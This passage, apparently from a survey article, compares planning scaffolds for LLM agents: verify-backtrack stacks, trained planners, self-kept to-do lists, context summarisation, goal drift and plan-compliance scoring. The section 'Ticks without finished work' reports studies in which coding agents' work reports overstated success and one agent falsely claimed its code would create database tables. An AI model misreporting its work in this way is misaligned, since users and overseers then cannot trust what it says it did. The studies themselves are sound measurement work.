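In all these designs, the model decides whether to think about preconditions. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) moved part of that decision into the program. Their scaffold wraps a ReAct agent and keeps a stack of goals, with the original task at the bottom and the current goal at the top. The program makes a separate model call to check the current goal before the agent acts on it, and again after a failure or an important change in the environment.

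| Part of the procedure | Done by |
|---|---|
| Storing the goals and deciding when to check one | Code |
| Judging whether the goal serves the task and can be attempted now | Model |
| Naming the missing prerequisite if it can't | Model |
| Rejecting prerequisites that repeat earlier ones or exceed the limits | Code |
| Putting the prerequisite on top, so that the agent works on it first | Code |
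| Choosing each action | Model |
| Counting failures and requesting a diagnosis after two in a row | Code |
| Picking one of four causes for the failures | Model |
| Turning the cause into a new subgoal, a retry or a return to the goal below | Code |

The released program divides the work slightly differently. The model often returns only whether the goal is ready and what is missing, and the controller works out whether the goal is complete or off course.

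In classical planning, a backward search looks up preconditions in the definitions of the planner's actions. Most tasks that language-model agents do have no such definitions, so here the model has to name the precondition. Once that precondition is on top of the stack, it becomes the current goal, and the program has the model check it in the same way.

For the five-day report, the agent might find at the first check that it can't deliver the report without the analysis, at the second that it can't do the analysis without the data, and at the third that it can't get the data without requesting access. It can request access immediately, so it does so on day one, without having calculated how long the steps will take. But if the model answers at the first check that work on the report can begin right away, which is true of the outline, the agent acts as a plain ReAct agent would.

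Liu and colleagues compared the loop with ReAct on three sets of tasks. ScienceWorld consists of simulated school experiments, and the AppWorld tasks are the harder of that benchmark's two test sets. The figures are success rates in percent, first with ReAct and then with the loop:

| Model | AppWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 → 30.7 | 81.3 → 87.3 | 33.2 → 47.4 |
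| GPT-4o | 30.2 → 31.7 | 85.1 → 94.8 | 50.7 → 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1 → 60.0 | 84.3 → 94.8 | 57.8 → 71.6 |

On AppWorld, the small Qwen model improved a great deal, while GPT-4o completed about 6 more tasks out of 417. In one of Qwen's tasks, the agent had to settle a dinner bill through a payment app. The ReAct agent kept sending requests without logging in until it ran out of steps. With the loop, the first rejected request triggered a check in which the model identified the missing login, and the agent then passed all ten of the task's tests.

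On AppWorld, Liu and colleagues had themselves worked out that agents tend to miss the login prerequisite. For the original task at the bottom of the stack, their prompt tells the model to check only for a missing login. The ReAct agent also had information about logging in, in its instructions and in a worked example, so the loop's advantage was largely that it had the model check for this at the right moment.

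Without the diagnosis call, the stack did worse than plain ReAct on the easier AppWorld tasks, where GPT-4o's success rate fell to 39.3%, compared with 48.8% for ReAct. With Qwen on the harder AppWorld set, the full loop used about twice as many tokens per task as ReAct, but fewer per solved task because it solved so many more.

### Training a model to write plans

Another option is to keep the fixed plan and improve the planner. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a separate model, EAGLET, to write one plan for each task. The executor gets the task and the whole plan, and the plan doesn't change afterwards.

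To produce the first training examples, they gave strong models such as GPT-5 a task and a record of its correct solution, and had the models write a plan that fitted the solution. A plan is much easier to write when the solution is already known. They then tested each plan on two executors, a novice and an expert version of the same model, and discarded it if either did worse with the plan than without it.

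In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the planner wrote new plans and received a reward based on how much they helped. For each of the two executors, the reward was

$$\hat{R} = \begin{cases} (1+\alpha)^{n-m} & \text{if } r_{\text{plan}} > r_{\text{no plan}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ measures how much of the task the executor completed, $n$ is the number of steps it took without the plan, $m$ is the number with it, and $\alpha$ sets how much shorter runs count. The planner got the sum for both executors, plus 1 for correct formatting, which is as much as it got for helping one executor without changing the number of steps. A plan earns nothing for a task that the executor can already complete alone, even if it saves a lot of steps. The reward also doesn't depend on how the planner arrived at the plan. Backward reasoning, forward reasoning and a well-chosen stock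 plan all earn the same if the executor does equally well.

Scores out of 100, averaged over ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, changed as follows. MPO is an earlier trained planner whose training data needed manual checking.

| Executor | No plan | MPO's plan | EAGLET's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

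The gain from EAGLET shrinks from 19.9 points for Llama, the weakest executor, to 3.6 for GPT-5, the strongest. Strong models may already do this planning themselves, but GPT-5 also had less room to improve. The plans closed 33% of the gap to a perfect score for Llama, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for GPT-5, a much gentler decline. Limited room for improvement is a less likely explanation for the Verify-Backtrack Loop's results on AppWorld, because GPT-4o was failing 70% of the tasks and still gained almost nothing. GPT-5, the strongest executor in any of these experiments, dates from 2025, so these results don't show how much current models would gain.

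Training the executor improved scores more than giving it EAGLET's plans did. A Llama-3.1-8B agent trained on such tasks by reinforcement learning scored 82.8 without any written plan, compared with 59.4 for the untrained model with EAGLET's plans. With the plans added, the trained agent scored 87.6. Si and colleagues estimate that training their planner took about an eighth of the resources needed to train an executor this way.

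### The designs compared

In the table, an executor's history covers only its own work. Whether executors actually keep to the plans they read is a separate matter.

| Design | Who writes the subgoals | Who orders them | What the executor sees | When the plan may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, AutoGPT | The acting call, if it writes any | The acting call | Objective and history, as far as it fits | At any step |
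| BabyAGI | Execution call at first, then task-creation call | Prioritisation call | Objective, one task, names of up to five earlier tasks | After every task |
| Plan-and-Solve | The call that solves the problem | The same call | The problem and its own plan | No separate revision |
| Plan-and-execute | Planner | Planner | One step and the history of that step | Never, unless there is a replanner |
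| ADaPT | Planner | Planner, using AND and OR | One task or subtask and its history | When the executor reports failure |
| ReAcTree | Any agent in the tree | The same agent, using three kinds of rule | Its own subgoal and history, plus retrieved examples | Agents can add subgoals but not revise them |
| Verify-Backtrack Loop | Checking and diagnosis calls, one subgoal at a time | Code, which puts each prerequisite first | Original task, current goal, history, relevant notes | After a check, or after two failures in a row |
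| EAGLET | Trained planner | Trained planner | Task, whole plan and history | Never |

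## To-do lists that the model keeps for itself

In plan-and-execute designs, one model call writes the list and another works through it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used a simpler design. The model that does the work also has a tool for writing a to-do list, and it decides when to add items and tick them off. The loop is the same as in ReAct, except that the model can also update the list.

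### What a list holds and how it gets back to the model

In March 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a single tool for to-do lists, TodoWrite. Each item had a task, a status (pending, in progress or completed) and a second wording of the task to display while it was under way. The model had to resend the whole list to change anything. By November, Claude Code normally offered four smaller tools. TaskCreate adds a task, TaskUpdate changes or deletes one, and TaskList and TaskGet read tasks back. According to Anthropic, Claude makes a list mostly for work that takes three or more distinct actions, or when the user asks for one or supplies several tasks. A user who supplies the tasks may also have chosen their order.

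*Omni-Workspace* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with video, audio, images and text, has a checklist tool with two useful differences: an item can be "blocked", and each item has a note for findings and remaining gaps. The program also adds the latest checklist to every request, so the model doesn't have to look for it.

| List | What the model changes | Where a later call finds it |
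|---|---|---|
| TodoWrite | The whole list | In the record of earlier tool calls |
| Task tools | One task at a time | In that record, or by calling TaskList |
| *Omni-Workspace* checklist | The whole list | In every request |
| Manus's todo.md | A text file | In the record of the latest rewrite, or by reading the file |

For the five-day report, the model might write "request data access, analyse, write up" and send the request on day one. While the office processes the request, TodoWrite has no good status for the first item. If the model marks it completed, the list doesn't show that the data are still missing. If the model leaves it in progress, it might send a second request. TodoWrite also has no field for deadlines or prerequisites, so they appear only if the model includes them in an item's text.

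### Why Manus rewrote its list

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) described how Manus, a general-purpose agent, created a file named todo.md for complex tasks and rewrote it as it worked. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, during which the agent could drift off topic or forget earlier goals. Each rewrite repeated the goals at the end of the context window, where Ji expected the model to pay more attention to them.

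Rewriting the list also suited Manus's use of caching to save money. Cached input for Claude Sonnet cost a tenth as much as uncached input, but changing earlier text makes the cache useless from that point on. Manus therefore only added text at the end of the context, so older versions of the list, with fewer items ticked off, stayed further up.

Ji wanted to avoid the "lost-in-the-middle" problem but gave no measurements of how much the file helped. The name comes from work by Nelson Liu and colleagues in 2023, who found that models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than at either end. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested whether this is still true. They placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text and counted correct answers, with 50 problems per condition. When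 the other text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, accuracy at the longest length changed as follows from end to middle, in percent:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-v2-Flash: 96 → 8 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 100 → 68 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-FlashX: 90 → 56 | GLM-5.1: 96 → 98 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 98 → 98 | V4-Pro: 100 → 96 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k2.5: 98 → 92 | Kimi-K2.6: 94 → 96 |

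With this filler, three of the four newer models did barely any worse when the problem was in the middle. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points there. Position may not be the only reason, since the model also has to work out which of many open questions to answer. With unrelated prose around the problem, most of the older models lost little or nothing. An agent's context window can resemble either case, since search results are mostly prose, but old to-do lists and instructions inside files look a lot like other open questions.

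The same experiment tested Manus's remedy by putting a second copy of the problem at the end of the context. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, it returned two of the four older models that needed it to their normal accuracy and left the other two 10 and 12 points short. Some of this benefit comes from repetition alone. When both copies were in the middle, Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92%, though Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%.

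The experiment included no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, and 64,000 tokens is a small part of a million-token window. Position seems to matter less within a short list. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in a list of up to ten and whether models followed it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the weakness to the kinds of retrieval needed to predict the training data, which would help explain why it varies so much between models. Putting the goals at the end is still an easy precaution, but the original reason for it is weaker for some newer models.

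### Ticks without finished work

When the model ticks off a task, it records its own judgment that the task is finished. The *Omni-Workspace* checklist explicitly works this way, and the program doesn't verify completion. If the judgment is wrong, the model reads its own false statement in later calls.

Better figures exist on the accuracy of coding agents' reports about their work than on the accuracy of their ticks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the record of what the agent had done. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now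 exist, but the code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent could have honestly ticked off this task, because it had written the code.

A list can also be accurate and fail to change what the agent does. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a project plan and a scripted conversation in which a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again. The agent succeeded only if it carried out every step that was due exactly once and did nothing else. These are the success rates of Qwen3-235B on projects with ten steps, in percent:

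| What the agent had | Without reasoning text | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and conversation | 38 | 80 |
| The same, plus an always accurate checklist | 55 | 80 |
| The same, plus a checklist it kept itself | 70 | – |
| The same, plus an instruction on what the current status requires | 84 | 88 |
| That instruction, plus a program that refuses wrong steps | 98 | 95 |

In one failure, the agent noted that the checklist showed a step as done and then did it again. It did better with its own unverified list than with a perfect list supplied from outside. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent is more likely to act on a status it has written than on one it has only read. Perhaps writing the status just makes the model think about it, which would fit with how much reasoning text helps in the top row. Even with its own list, the agent repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times in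 128 conversations.

### What disappears when the scaffold summarises

Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex summarise a full context window by default, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). OpenAI also says it trained one model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to shorten its context in this way. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of model-written summaries become less predictable as the text to summarise gets longer.

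Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet, and no deriving their version from the original or wrapping it. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

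Task scores suffered much less. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the scaffold summarised at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early summaries on one benchmark, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60. Salle and colleagues attribute the small effect to the files on disk, which an agent can read again. An agent can also reread a to-do file, but such a list typically contains what to build, which summaries tend to keep anyway. A rule such as "don't touch the payment code" isn't a task to tick off, so a list would preserve it only if the model deliberately wrote it there.

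Agents can also lose their place in a task when all the facts are still available. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, where an agent can look up the state of the simulated apps again at any time. Right after a summary, the share of actions that failed rose by about 11 percentage points, and agents repeated more of their earlier calls. When an agent had finished the work and only needed to end the task, it did so in 45% of samples with a summary, 67% with the full history, and 77% with only the most recent text. That comparison used a budget of only 2,000 tokens, so these numbers probably exaggerate the problem for current products. They still suggest that an agent can judge where it is in a task better from its recent actions than from a summary of them.

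### Drift from the original objective

A list can be up to date and survive every summary while the agent works towards the wrong outcome. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this kind of goal drift in a simulated investment fund. In one version, the objective was to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this phase was over, sell the polluting stocks and buy clean ones. Their score for drift through purchases was

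$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of its available budget that the agent put into stocks that fit the objective, and $\phi_b$ is the share in a comparison run with the same objective but no earlier phase and no pressure. If an agent invests 80% correctly in the comparison run and 60% in the test, it scores 0.2.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score of zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Agents more often failed to sell the old stocks than bought the wrong new ones. In another version, the objective stayed the same, but emails and news articles contained arguments against it. When the instructions simply stated that the objective was profit, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful wording ("your one and only goal") left very little drift.

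Arike and colleagues tested whether drift comes from the growing distance between the objective and the latest output, as Manus's explanation implies. When they replaced the whole profit phase with a single token, repeated until the text was just as long, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be copying their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this interpretation weren't statistically significant. Ji noticed something similar when Manus began repeating the same actions while reviewing a batch of 20 CVs.

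Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 rounds of contrary emails and news in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, with its record in the context window, many continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. Several of the others recognised the right objective and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

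In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the objective in the instructions after 15 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old objective without reasoning text, but switched to the new one with reasoning text. So an objective in the context window can influence the next action less than the record of past actions does. Neither experiment tested a to-do list. A list that restates the current objective might help, as more forceful instructions did, but a list full of tasks for the old objective would add to the pattern that the agent copies.

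### How often to plan, and whether to write the plan down

Manus later stopped constantly rewriting its to-do list. According to *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Schmid, 2025), Ji said in a webinar that rewriting todo.md had used about 30% of the tokens in early versions. The main agent now calls a separate planner, which returns a structured plan, and the scaffold puts that plan into the context window only when the agent needs it. This is close to the plan-and-execute design, except that the main agent decides when to ask for a plan.

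Frequent planning can also make an agent worse. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe an agent that decides at each step whether to write a new plan ($d_t = 1$) or keep the old one ($d_t = 0$):

$$p_t = \begin{cases} \text{a new plan} & \text{if } d_t = 1 \\ p_{t-1} & \text{if } d_t = 0 \end{cases} \qquad C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

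A new plan is worth writing if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the tokens and time it uses and the instability it adds. Replanning more often increases the instability, and better plans reduce it. An agent that replans at every step can abandon one subgoal halfway because its next plan puts another first.

In one study, Llama-3.3-70B planned at fixed intervals in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a graph that the agent could only partly see. In both, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency, rather than never or at every step. In the graph search, it backtracked most when it planned at every step. Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never.

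Training did work for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Paglieri and colleagues first trained it on 1,024 recorded games with plans at varying intervals, and then used reinforcement learning. It scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's 0.379, and used 85% fewer tokens. With plans written by a person, it could also collect diamonds, the last achievement in the game, which it never managed alone. This suggests that it was limited more by its planning than by its ability to carry out a plan.

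When researchers raised the penalty for tokens spent on plans, the agent wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its results didn't suffer much. They take this as a sign that the model had begun to plan internally, but it could equally have learned a routine for Crafter, the game it trained on.

Anthropic has stopped providing a to-do list by default for newer models in Claude Code. As of November 2026, only Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models get TodoWrite and the Task tools automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Anthropic advises developers to switch the tools back on only if their own software reads the list, for example to show progress to a user.

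The change is weak evidence that the newer models plan internally. The context window still contains the objective and, unless a summary has replaced it, a record of finished work. The model can also write a plan in its reasoning text, where a user might never see it. The documentation gives no measurements, so it's unclear whether the newer models do better without the list, equally well, or slightly worse at a lower cost.

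Other recent results suggest that strong models don't need much added structure. Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared several scaffolds on travel and shopping plans, document research and software repairs. With GPT-5.6-luna, a plain ReAct loop succeeded on 44.5% of tasks on average. Four systems with more structure scored between 5% and 23%, and one of these, which separates planning from execution, scored 13%. Some of these scores are so low that the systems may not have suited the models or the limits of the test. Their own system, which leaves the planning to the agent but collects the relevant evidence for each requirement before every decision, raised the average to 50.2%.

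The experiment with the scripted conversations also tested a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. With reasoning text and instructions that included a rule to do each step only once, it got all 32 conversations right without a checklist. The conversation already contained everything it needed to know about finished steps. The instructions listed the steps and their prerequisites, so the model had to keep track of a plan but did not have to create one.

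## How closely agents follow a plan placed in their context

Many of the scaffolds described so far show the model a plan but don't enforce it. The agent can skip a step, change the order or work on something else, and this is often not visible in the end result. Two studies from 2026 compared written plans with what agents then did. One varied the plan in a coding agent's instructions, and the other compared plans that agents only read with plans that the program itself carries out.

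### A score for plan compliance

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, analysed 16,991 trajectories of SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for repairing software. Its standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

- Navigation (N): find and read the code that the bug report is about.
- Reproduction (R): write a new test that fails because of the bug.
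- Patch (P): edit the code.
- Validation (V): run that test and write further ones to check the fix.

A program assigns each action to a phase, which turns a trajectory into a short string of phase letters. The method comes from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), which used three phases, none of them for reproduction. A run that goes through the plan once is written NRPV, and a run that finds the code, edits it and stops is written NP.

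Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $L$ the set of phases that occur in the trajectory. Liu and colleagues compute three scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap L|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{LIS}{m}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup L|}$$

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all, and fidelity drops when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. To compute the order score, the program takes the phases in plan order and lists the step at which each first occurs. $LIS$ is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of this list. In one run, the agent began with reproduction, so the list for N, R, P and V was 5, 1, 8, 10. One of the longest increasing subsequences is 1, 8, 10, so $LIS$ is 3 and the order score is 3/4.

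Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PC = (\text{coverage} \cdot \text{order} \cdot \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

An agent that only navigates and patches covers two of the four phases, so its coverage is 0.5. The two phases occur in the right order, but the order score divides by four, so it is also 0.5. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 1. Its compliance is $(0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

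| Run under the four-phase plan | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRPV, with some phases repeated later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NRPV plus one other kind of work | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| RNPV | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| NRP | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| NP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

A skipped phase lowers the score more than a phase in the wrong place, because it counts against both coverage and order. Only the first occurrence of each phase counts, so an agent that validates its first patch and then makes ten more edits without testing them can still score 1. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the work, so a test that checks the wrong thing still counts as reproduction.

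### Changing the plan

Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral. All four are far behind the best models of late 2026. Most of the trajectories come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users reported in open-source software. Each model attempted all 500 with the standard plan and with seven variations, one of which was no plan.

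With the standard plan, Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also did a lot of work outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (fidelity 0.99) but often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase when the problem was easy and the report already included the bug's location. It followed the plan more closely on harder problems.

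Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs where they solved the problem. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely when it failed, though this could be chance. It could also happen if an agent follows the plan mainly on hard problems, which it is more likely to fail. Comparing solved and unsolved runs therefore can't show whether following the plan helps, and changing the plan is a better test.

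The table below shows the results for three of the models. DeepSeek-R1 had a technical fault, so its results need separate treatment. Regression tests are a project's existing tests, which show whether an edit has broken something that used to work.

| Change to the plan | What the agents did | Problems solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small kept most of the workflow, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly just navigated and patched | Slightly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, clearly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
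| Reproduction left out | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did it, but less consistently than with no plan | Fewer for all three |
| Validation left out | All three still did some validation | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Regression tests added at the start and end | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran them unasked; DeepSeek-V3 got caught up in setting up tests and reading their output | About the same for the first two, fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
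| Summary of changes added at the end | Little difference | About the same |
| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating; Devstral-small kept the old order | 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for the other two |
| Plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more, the others about as much as before | More for all three |

Small differences in these results mean little because outcomes vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, Devstral-small got the same result every time on only 308 of the 500 problems, and GPT-5 mini on 401. On the problems where DeepSeek-V3's results were consistent, its gain from the new order disappeared.

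Leaving the step of reproducing the bug out of the plan hurt more than having no plan. With no plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug at least some of the time. With a plan that went straight from navigation to patching, they did so less often, although nobody had told them not to. Omitting a step apparently works partly as an instruction to skip it, so an incomplete plan can suppress something the model would have done well by itself.

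Liu and colleagues also tried 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that is less likely to be in the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and the two DeepSeek models spent most of their effort repeatedly navigating and patching without reaching validation. The 31 problems are those that at least one of the models had solved with the standard plan, so the sample is small and favourable.

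### The same workflow without the plan

Deleting a list and watching what the agent does next can show where the order of its steps came from. In a large set of runs with no plan, the instructions were only to change the code so that it met the requirements in the bug report. Devstral-small still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in most of these runs, with some other work in between, so the written plan was largely redundant for this model.

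Training is the most likely explanation, since programmers have worked this way for decades and developers train coding models on records of successful repairs. But Devstral-small could also have inferred each time that it should reproduce the bug before fixing it, and the sequence of phases would look the same in either case.

An agent can get a high compliance score without following the plan. Devstral-small scores high on coverage and order with the standard plan, but it would score fairly high even without reading it. The reordered plan is more informative because it conflicts with the model's usual order, and Devstral-small didn't follow the new order. Even then, the formula lowers the score only slightly: an agent that ignores the new order completely and produces NRPV has a coverage of 1, an order score of 0.75 and a compliance of 0.91.

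Unlike the other models, the two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched when they had no plan, so the plan had prompted the other phases when they occurred. DeepSeek-V3 behaved similarly when the plan left out only reproduction. Its average scores were then about 0.67 for coverage, 0.67 for order and 0.98 for fidelity, almost exactly what a run with only navigation and patching (NP) gets under a plan of navigation, patching and validation (NPV).

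DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least, yet removing the plan hurt it far more than it hurt Devstral-small or GPT-5 mini. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models' runs were shorter and often ended too early. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can guide the reasoning at each step even when the agent doesn't carry out its phases. For example, a mention of validation might make an agent read the code more carefully even if it never runs a test. The score would not capture this effect because it measures only which phases occur.

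However, DeepSeek-R1 also tended to fail when its instructions changed. When reproduction was left out, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 of the 500 problems, so the scaffold couldn't run them and eventually ended the attempt. When a request for a summary was added at the end, it made the same error in 413. These failures are poor evidence of the model's ability to repair software, because having to write a summary shouldn't affect that ability. The same fault may have contributed to its losses without a plan, so the drop for DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence that a poorly followed plan can still help.

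Each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems only when it had no plan. After Liu and colleagues excluded problems whose results varied from run to run, between 4 and 16 of these remained per model. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass it, while the agent without the plan skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The agent without the plan may have understood the bug or remembered the published fix from its training data. If it remembered the fix, the plan led the agent to work through the problem instead of recalling the answer, and it wasn't capable enough to solve it that way.

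### Reminders

SWE-agent's plan is in the instructions at the start of the context window and stays there for the whole run. The agent can therefore forget the plan only in the sense that the text loses influence as error messages, files and earlier reasoning accumulate after it. Repeating the plan every five steps should counter this, and all four models did solve more problems with the reminders. The gain remained when only problems with stable results were counted.

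But compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The other models solved more problems while following the four phases about as closely as before. Liu and colleagues observed that reminders stopped agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. This can make a run succeed when it would have failed, without changing its sequence of phases. They did not test repeating some other text every five steps, so part of the benefit could also come from any interruption that mentions the task.

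*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) looked at forgetting more directly, by tracking one standing instruction through coding sessions. It reports that with each further function the agent wrote, the odds that it followed the instruction fell by about 5.6% on average, a rate that would lower the odds by 44% over ten functions. The decline wasn't steady, though, and the researchers noticed it while exploring their data, not in a planned test. Agents that missed the instruction early in a run still followed it 55% of the time afterwards, so it still had some effect, though not a reliable one.

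Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing over a long conversation. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models' drift levelled off in both rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations. When the models were reminded of the goal, it levelled off at a lower level.

Tying reminders to particular situations times them better than sending them at a fixed interval. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose scaffold does this. Its developers had seen agents stop with half the to-do list unfinished, or give up after a failed edit although their instructions said to reread the file and try again. OpenDev's scaffold now inserts a short message just before the point where the agent would otherwise go wrong. The message only restates an existing instruction and is sent as if it came from the user. The scaffold's code has to recognise each situation,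 so keeping to the plan depends partly on the program and less on the model.

A model can also learn when to give reminders. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for when stored information stops influencing what the agent does. It adds a separate memory agent that decides whether to remind the acting agent of something. Reinforcement learning improved the timing of these reminders, though the memory agent still runs on a fixed schedule.

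*OPRD* (2026) describes a training method meant to make reminders unnecessary. After a coding agent fails, the method generates reminders that would have helped. Some turn the results of the final tests into guidance for the whole task, and others address a single decision that the agent could have made better. A teacher model sees these reminders during training, and a student model learns to act like the teacher without seeing them. To the extent that this works, the student follows such guidance without having it in its context window, so a reader has no text there to compare with its behaviour.

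### Plans as text and plans enforced by code

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own plans and compared three ways of working. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, all from 2026.

The first is plain ReAct, without a plan made in advance. With a text plan, the model chooses a type of plan and writes it, and the same ReAct loop then runs with the plan in its context. With an enforced plan, the program passes the task to an executor built for that type of plan. There are four types:

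| Type | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Works through a fixed list without changing it |
| Sequential | Runs one step, then has the model revise the remaining steps if necessary |
| Hierarchical | Has one model call split the task into subgoals and gives these to separate workers |
| Search | Has the model write up to four rival plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a model pick the best run |

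ALFWorld, the simulated household from the ReAct experiments, showed the largest differences. The figures are the percentage of 134 tasks that agents completed, averaged over three runs of the experiment:

| Model | Plain ReAct | Text plan | Enforced plan, type chosen by the model | Best enforced type for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
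| Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |

A text plan hardly helped, even though the plans looked fine. A model that saw only the goal, the available tools and the plan gave DeepSeek-V4's text plans an average score of 2.84 out of 3. It gave the same average to the plans for the sequential executor, which completed 63% of tasks. In general, these scores barely predicted whether the agent would succeed.

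Oota and colleagues also checked whether agents with text plans had followed them. Their program counted a plan as followed only if it could match every step, in order, to the agent's actions, with extra actions allowed in between. On ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and Mind2Web (a set of tasks on websites), agents followed the plan in 22% to 45% of runs, except for Gemma 4 on SWE-bench, with 12%. The figures for a fourth benchmark, WebArena, are inconsistent, but agents seem to have followed their plans more often there.

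Longer plans survived less often. These are the percentages of runs on ALFWorld in which the agent kept its plan:

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
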